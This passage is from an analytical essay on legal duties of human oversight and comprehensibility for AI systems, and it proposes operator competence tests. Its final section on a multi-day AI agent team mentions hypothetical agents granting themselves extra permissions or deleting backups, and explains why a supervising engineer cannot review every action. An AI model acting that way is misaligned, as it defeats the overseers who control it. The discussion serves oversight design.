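Training is the most common reply. Some of the evidence is encouraging, but it covers two different kinds of training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions with 20 residents, those further along in their medical training were much less susceptible to automation bias. This suggests that expertise in the task, which takes years to acquire, protects people. Training people about AI is quicker, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when combined with such training. Green notes that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. An hour's course for recruiters is unlikely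 to achieve more than years of radiology experience did in the mammogram experiment.

Better interfaces are more promising. The note about the odd apartment helped because it showed people where to look rather than how the formula worked. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* draws on two experiments by Chen and colleagues in which showing similar past cases was the only kind of explanation that improved non-experts' overall accuracy. A sepsis alert could apply both ideas by flagging a missing blood test and displaying three similar patients and their outcomes. When the AI's confidence was low, Bansal and colleagues also explained its second choice. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve, because doubting its answer did not give them a better one.

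An institution can also share the work of oversight among several people. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's oversight article into questions for providers and employers, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether their disagreements with the AI lead to updates. A second overseer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses half of the tool's errors, together they miss a quarter, but two recruiters who have both seen the same score of 71 may miss mostly the same ones. The employer decides who sees what, and when. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly treats oversight first as a problem of organisational design and then as one of interface design.

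Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would have to show that the decision suits an algorithm, since some decisions require too much individual judgement, and that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. If the agency intends to rely on human overseers, it would also need experiments showing that people can oversee the algorithm effectively, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and would have to keep monitoring the overseers afterwards. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.

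This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, and it would have exposed the Detroit police department's reliance on its detectives. However, it is slow, and a private employer doesn't answer to a city council. A regulator would have to approve the employer's evidence, or the employer would be approving its own.

### What a law can assume about explanations

A law that requires explanations can help an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal, or an auditor who has weeks to examine a model. But the experiments do not support the assumption that operators who receive explanations will understand the system and catch its mistakes. Neither proof that a heatmap is faithful to the model nor a survey in which nurses call it helpful would show that a nurse can "correctly interpret" an output, the phrase used in Article 14 of the AI Act.

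If legislators want operators to catch errors, they should require test evidence that operators do so at their normal workload. Some test cases must contain wrong outputs, because an operator who accepts every output looks competent as long as the system is right. If the operators fail the test, the law should not treat their oversight as a reason to tolerate a less reliable system.

Some faults are also much easier to find without relying on operators. Hundreds of clinicians looked at heatmaps without reliably recognising the biased models. An auditor could have found the fault in the pneumonia model by changing the patient's age from 79 to 80 and running the model again.

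## Whether the duty can be stated and enforced

The main legal regimes answer the five questions about comprehensibility in very different ways.

| Regime | Who must understand? | What? | How well? | When? | What proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war (Additional Protocol I) | Those who plan or decide on an attack | The target and the expected civilian harm | As far as is feasible | Before and during the attack | The state's own weapons review |
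| FDA exemption for medical software | The health care professional | The basis of a recommendation | Enough not to rely primarily on the software | Before a decision that is not urgent | The developer's own assessment |
| US credit law (Regulation B) | The applicant, and so someone working for the lender | The principal reasons for a refusal | Specifically and accurately | Within 30 days | The notice, which an examiner can compare with the model |
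| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | Its capacities, limitations and output | "Properly" and "correctly" | While the system is in use | Usually the provider's own assessment |
| US aviation (section 25.1302) | Qualified pilots | What the equipment is doing, and why | Well enough to work safely and intervene | During flight | Trials and tests that the FAA accepts |
| Italian administrative law | The public authority, the citizen and the judge | How the algorithm reached its result | Well enough to check the result against the law | When someone challenges a decision | The authority's account, which a court reviews |

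None of these regimes sets a numerical standard for how well anyone must understand the system. The aviation rule is the only one under which an authority regularly watches operators use the equipment before approving it.

A sceptic could argue that no legislature can do better:

1. An authority can enforce a duty only if different assessors, given the same evidence, would agree on whether someone had complied.
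2. Understanding has no test that would produce such agreement.
3. For the most capable systems, nobody can verify that an explanation is faithful, so nobody knows what a correct understanding would be.
4. The duty is therefore either empty, because any plausible explanation satisfies it, or a ban, because nothing does.

### Duties that courts enforce without agreement

Courts have long enforced duties on which assessors disagree. Under negligence law, a surgeon must pay compensation if her failure to take reasonable care harms a patient. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians review the same 319 reports of patients who did badly after leaving hospital. The physicians judged whether medical care had caused each outcome, which is also an issue in negligence cases. One physician blamed the care in 7% of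 cases and another in 68%, and the 30 never unanimously blamed it. Their agreement score was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Courts cope with disagreement between experts because one judge or jury decides after hearing experts from both sides, and a higher court can correct mistakes. Decided cases also make the meaning of a word like "reasonable" clearer over time. The first premise is therefore too strong. Assessors of a duty do not always have to agree, as long as somebody has the authority to settle their disagreements.

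But when conduct is judged after an accident, the severity of the harm can bias the judgment. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, prepared two versions of 21 anaesthesia cases that differed only in how badly the patient was injured. Reviewers were about 30% more likely to consider the care substandard if the injury was severe. A court deciding after a patient's death whether a nurse had "properly" understood a sepsis alert would probably be prone to the same bias. Testing nurses' understanding before anyone is hurt avoids it.

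The law on consent to treatment is a closer parallel because it is meant to help patients understand what they are agreeing to. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks, and that overwhelming a patient with technical information does not fulfil this duty. But the English High Court had earlier declined, in *Al Hamwi v Johnston* (2005), to make doctors ensure that patients understand, which it considered too onerous. Judges can therefore decide most of these cases from what the doctor said and did, without measuring what the patient understood. In 2026, the experts in Geneva and the EU legislature similarly retreated from a duty to ensure understanding.

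Courts expect more precision when a breach leads to a penalty. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside findings that broadcasters had aired indecent material, because the regulator had changed its interpretation of the rule without warning them. The government argued that Fox could not complain because the regulator had declined to fine it. According to FindLaw's summary, the court rejected this argument because companies are entitled to fair notice of what a rule prohibits and should not have to depend on a regulator's leniency.

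European judges are somewhat more tolerant of vague laws. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products reserved for pharmacies, such as vitamin C. The legal definition of a medicine was unclear in borderline cases, but a professional could have taken legal advice.

An authority could meet most of these concerns by first ordering a company to run a specific test by a specific date, then fining the company only if it disobeyed. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching requirements, including transparency and human oversight, to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. These criteria could help the authority decide how demanding the test should be.

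### Tests of understanding that already exist

The second premise has some support. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that an inspector can check documentation or accuracy against fixed thresholds, but that traditional compliance testing does not easily fit the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight. There is no agreed test of understanding in general, but medicines regulators have tested for two decades whether people understand enough for a particular task.

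EU law requires the leaflet in a box of medicine to be clear enough for users to act appropriately. For medicines authorised since 30 October 2005, companies have had to support this with evidence from consultations with patients. A 2009 European Commission guideline, reproduced by Kosovo's medicines agency AKPPM (2025), describes one acceptable method. An interviewer gives the leaflet to 20 people who might need the medicine, including some who find written information difficult, but no doctors, nurses or pharmacists. The interviewer usually asks 12 to 15 questions, in random order and worded differently from the leaflet. Participants have to find the information, put it in their own words and show that they would act on it correctly.

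At least 16 of the 20 must succeed on each question, though not necessarily the same 16. A company cannot combine results across questions, so perfect answers about storing the tablets do not make up for poor answers about an overdose. Romania's National Medicines Agency (2010) adopted the guideline's approach, and in Croatia, HALMED's *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026) still refer companies to the guideline. The pass mark is low, however, because a result of 16 out of 20 shows with 95% confidence only that about 60% of patients would succeed.

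American rules for nonprescription medicines are stricter about statistics. The law requires labels that are likely to be "read and understood by the ordinary individual" under normal conditions of purchase and use. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends that companies set a target comprehension rate for each main message beforehand, based on how serious a misunderstanding would be. The test succeeds only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target. Participants should also explain their yes-or-no answers, because guessing would be right half the time.

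In 2018 the FDA tested a draft label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, on 710 people, about a third of whom had low literacy. The most important message was to call 911 immediately. The lower end of the confidence interval for the share of people who understood it had to reach 90%. In the test, 641 people (90.3%) understood it, but the lower end was 87.9%, so the message fell about 14 correct answers short.

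The FDA accepted the label anyway. Its reviewers explained in *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* that the result was close, the scoring had been strict, and further analysis suggested that the people most likely to use naloxone understood the message better than their scores indicated. The decision was probably sensible, since more than 42,000 Americans had died of opioid overdoses in 2016. But a pass mark that an authority can set aside works partly as a standard, in Kaplow's sense, and a company that fails by a similar margin will ask for the same treatment.

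These tests measure what people understand, which may differ from what they do. The FDA warns that label studies do not predict behaviour, and it recommends a separate kind of study to test whether people can correctly decide if a medicine is suitable for them. In its guidance on medical devices, the FDA gives the example of people who read a warning to disinfect a finger before pricking it and knew about the risk of infection, but skipped the step and explained that "that's just not how I do it".

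### When nobody can verify the explanation

The third premise is largely true. No current method gives a complete and verified explanation of a large language model's output. But a tester can find out many of the things an operator needs to know without such an explanation. For example, the tester can edit a job application and rerun the recruitment tool, or remove a blood test result and see how a sepsis alert responds.

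The premise therefore counts against a duty to understand how a model computes its output, but not against a duty to anticipate what it will do in stated conditions.

Sometimes the operator does not need to understand the system, because a simpler program can check its output. An AI system can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof checker, such as the one in the software Lean, rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Mathematicians who trust the checker can accept a proof of 100,000 lines that none of them has read.

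Operators still have to understand what a proof establishes. Suppose a company asks an AI system to write a sorting program and prove that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the company also has to specify that the output must contain the same items as the input. Somebody has to understand this specification, but it may be only two lines long.

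This approach works if people can write down exactly what counts as correct, for example that an infusion pump's software never requests more than a set dose. They cannot write down exactly what makes someone a good job applicant or what shows that a patient is about to develop sepsis.

The sceptic's conclusion is therefore too broad. A duty to understand how a large language model computes its answers would for now amount to a ban on using one, but a duty to pass a test on a particular task would ban only the uses where operators fail the test. The law already contains bans of this kind, such as the one on attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit.

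### Performance instead of explanation

Other critics think legislators could require comprehensibility but should not. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments whose workings nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century without being sure why it works. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing theories that were wrong. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not.

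London concludes that regulators should restrict each AI system to tasks that tests have shown it performs accurately. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if those models are less accurate and nothing offsets the loss.

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of explanation methods. A doctor who sees a highlighted area of a scan, for example, may assume that the model detected whatever she would have looked for there. They recommended rigorous validation instead, though they thought explanations could still help developers find faults. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warned in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

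One reply is that conditions change after validation. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

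London answers that the network was right about deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for something else. This is true, but somebody has to notice the difference before the network is misused. More testing on the old records would not have helped, because most patients with asthma in those records had survived.

Validation also cannot settle an individual complaint. If a loan model is right 95% of the time, a refused applicant still wants to know whether it was wrong in her case. To challenge the decision, she needs to point to a specific error, such as a debt on her file that belongs to someone else.

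Critics of opaque systems also appeal to responsibility. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* recommends letting physicians reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, and notes that possible liability affects how they behave. London's example suggests that responsibility may require less. Nobody blames a psychiatrist for not knowing how lithium works, but she would be at fault for not monitoring the level in her patient's blood, because a useful dose is close to a poisonous one. She has to know what can go wrong, how to detect it and what to do next.

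*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explainability. That seems right, but London's emphasis on testing should extend to the people who supervise these tools. Clinicians in the heatmap experiment did worse with a biased model than without any AI, even when they could see the explanations. Regulators should not rely on an untested theory that operators will catch a system's mistakes, just as doctors should not rely on an untested theory about a drug.

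### A specimen clause

A clause based on such tests would be too detailed for a general law like the AI Act, but it could go into a sector's own rules or a harmonised standard. It might read:

> The provider must name each operator group and state its task, the time available and the conditions in which it may use the system. Before the provider supplies the system for that task, an independent body must test a random sample of the group with their usual training, tools, workload and time. Each operator must decide what to do in 20 cases that neither the provider nor the deployer has seen. In 12 cases the system's output is correct. In the other eight it is wrong or missing, or the case lies outside the stated conditions. An operator passes by acting correctly in at least ten of the 12 cases and seven of the eight, with no mistake in any case the authority has marked as critical. The group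 passes if the results show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of its members would pass. After each update, the provider must run the new version on test cases held by the independent body. If the output changes in more than 2% of cases, or in any critical case, the body must test new operators before anyone uses the new version. If the group fails, the provider may not count the group's oversight as a safeguard, and may supply the system for that task only after showing that the system is acceptably safe even if operators accept every output.

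The questions concern actions because a nurse can describe an alert well and still respond to it badly. With two sets of cases, an operator can't pass by accepting every output or rejecting every output. An operator who flips a coin has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing.

The test is demanding. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong. Someone with that success rate on each of the eight difficult cases would have about a 2% chance of getting seven right.

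The thresholds are also partly arbitrary. A legislature could reasonably choose 80% or 99% instead of 90%, depending on how much harm a mistake would cause. Enforcement depends on everyone knowing the figure before the test.

### How many operators to test

The calculation for weapons trials without failures also gives the sample size here. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of all nurses would pass, the tester needs a random sample of at least 29, all of whom pass (0.9²⁹ is 4.7%). The usual sample for a medical device is 15, which is too small. If all 15 pass, the tester can conclude with the same confidence only that at least about 82% of all nurses would.

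If one nurse fails, the sample has to include at least 46, and if two fail, at least 61.

A test with 29 nurses is easy to arrange but often unfair to the provider. If 95% of nurses would pass, which is well above the requirement, the chance that all 29 pass is only 23%. To raise the chance of success to about 80%, the tester needs roughly 180 nurses and can allow 11 failures. A start-up with three customers could not arrange a test that large, though the maker of a widely used sepsis alert could.

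A provider might repeat the small test until it succeeds. If exactly 90% of nurses would pass, ten separate samples of 29 have a 38% chance of producing at least one in which every nurse passes. The independent body would therefore have to register every test in advance and count all the results.

Updates add to the cost. For medical devices, whether a company should submit new test data depends on the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing safeguards, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*. These criteria work for a redesigned screen, but a new model can give different outputs on the same screen. The fifth paragraph of the specimen clause is therefore based on changes in output. The provider can check thousands of cases automatically and needs to recruit operators again only if enough outputs change.

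### Who sets the questions

In European leaflet tests, the company can write its own questions. The Commission's guideline forbids trivial ones, and the company has to send the questions and answers to the authority. These safeguards have not always worked. *Lesbarkeitsprüfungen von Packungsbeilagen*, a German analysis of the first three years, found that interview quality varied widely and that the assessment focused too much on reaching certain percentages. It identified the choice of questions as one of the most critical points for authorities to check.

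An independent body is more likely to ask difficult questions, but it needs help from people who know the work. Nurses know which false alarms are most convincing, and the provider knows which inputs the system handles badly. Both could propose cases without being told which ones the body uses.

Keeping the test cases secret matters because providers will otherwise train operators for the test. If a course covers only the 20 known cases, nearly everyone will pass but few will be better at handling a new one. The body can detect this by mixing new cases with old ones and comparing the scores. Some teaching to the test is welcome, however, if the cases fairly represent the job. A nurse who practises recognising missing blood results is then learning a skill she needs.

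Ordinary levels of attention are harder to reproduce in a test. People who know they are being tested look for mistakes, especially when eight of the 20 cases contain a problem, whereas a nurse on a ward may go a whole shift without encountering such a problem. Airport security partly solves this by having X-ray machines occasionally insert a fake weapon into the image of a real bag. A recruitment tool could similarly include invented applicants, but a sepsis alert could not safely include invented patients during live care, because responding to them would take nurses away from real ones.

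### The clause applied to a sepsis alert, a loan model and a weapon

The sepsis alert suits the clause well because nurses perform the same short task many times and hospitals have records of what happened to past patients. Since experts disagree about individual cases, the body could use only cases on which several reviewers agree, as Forster and colleagues recommend for judging medical harm. This would make the test somewhat easier than real work. The difficult cases should include false alarms, missing laboratory results and patients with sepsis for whom no alarm sounds. Often nobody could tell within a minute whether an alarm is false, so the correct action may be to order a blood test.

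If the nurses fail, the hospital may not have to give up the alert. It could send a doctor to every alarm, and use the alert if trials show that this helps patients. But it would have to stop treating the nurses' judgement as protection against false alarms.

Testers can determine what a loan model would do by running it. They could give a loan officer 20 refusals and ask her how to respond to each applicant. Eight of the refusals might contain an error, either somebody else's debts in the file or a wrong list of reasons from the software. The officer should have the tools she uses at work, including a button that edits an application and reruns the model. If the model were a simple points table, most officers would probably pass after a short course. If it were a neural network that uses hundreds of inputs, the result would depend mostly on how well the button works.

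The test could not show whether the refusals were right, because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The clause also has no effect on refusals that no employee reads, since there is no operator to test. A duty like the one in Regulation B works better for these refusals because an examiner can compare the stated reasons with the model.

The operators of the radar-hunting munition are the commanders who decide where to launch it and how long it flies. Testers could give each commander 20 attack plans, including some that should be rejected because a clinic is nearby or because the flight is so long that the information about the area will go out of date. With training, commanders could probably pass this test.

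The munition that recognises tanks with a neural network is harder to supervise. Testers can use simulations to find out which tractors it would attack in bad light, but a commander is unlikely to predict this. She might pass if the stated conditions cover only empty desert and fail if they include farmland. The clause would then amount to a ban on using the munition over farmland, unless the state could show that the munition was safe enough without her judgement. Additional Protocol I already requires nearly the same result.

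For weapons, the main weakness is enforcement. Few states would give an independent body access to a secret munition, and an enemy can change the conditions after the test. A state could adopt the clause for its own forces, as the United States adopted Directive 3000.09, but it could waive the clause whenever it became inconvenient.

### A team of AI agents that works for days

Suppose a payments company has 12 AI agents move its customer accounts to a new database. The job takes four days, and one engineer supervises it. If each agent takes one action a minute, day and night, they take 69,120 actions in total. The engineer would need 192 hours to spend ten seconds reading each one, twice as long as the job takes.

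She will therefore probably rely on a summary written by another agent. Like the loan officer who reads half a page instead of 60, she cannot tell from the summary what it leaves out. Checking a sample helps only a little. If she reads 300 random actions and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the actions are harmful, but that could still be nearly 700 actions. Even one could be enough to cause serious harm, for example by deleting the backups.

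To apply the clause, testers need cases with known answers. They could use records of earlier jobs, add faults such as an agent that gives itself extra permissions, and ask engineers when they would stop the team. But watching 20 complete jobs would take each engineer 80 days, and the provider might replace the model before the test ended. The testers would have to use short excerpts instead, which would spare engineers the hardest part of their real task, working out where to look.

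The cases would also contain only faults that somebody had already noticed or imagined. Even if all 29 engineers passed, the result would be weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind of fault on the third night of a real job.

The clause therefore fails to test whether someone can supervise the whole job. Enforcing it strictly would ban agent teams from any job where safety depends on such supervision, including jobs the agents usually do well.

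The company can avoid much of this problem by changing what the engineer has to decide. The agents could work on a copy of the database, with no access to the original. When they finish, an ordinary program could compare every customer's details and balance in the two databases. The engineer would have to understand this comparison but not the 69,120 actions. She would then decide whether to switch to the copy, and the company could keep the original in case of problems.

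Testers can build cases for that decision, such as one where the comparison leaves out closed accounts, or one where all the balances match but two customers' addresses have been swapped. Each case might take half an hour, so an engineer could complete the test in two days.

Other jobs have no such final check. If the agents negotiate with suppliers, any message they send can immediately commit the company, and nobody can write a program that decides whether a concession was wise. The engineer could approve each contract, but if she received 200 a day, she would have little more than two minutes for each. A legislature that did not want to ban such teams would have to rely on other safeguards, such as a limit on the agents' spending and a period in which the company can cancel their agreements.
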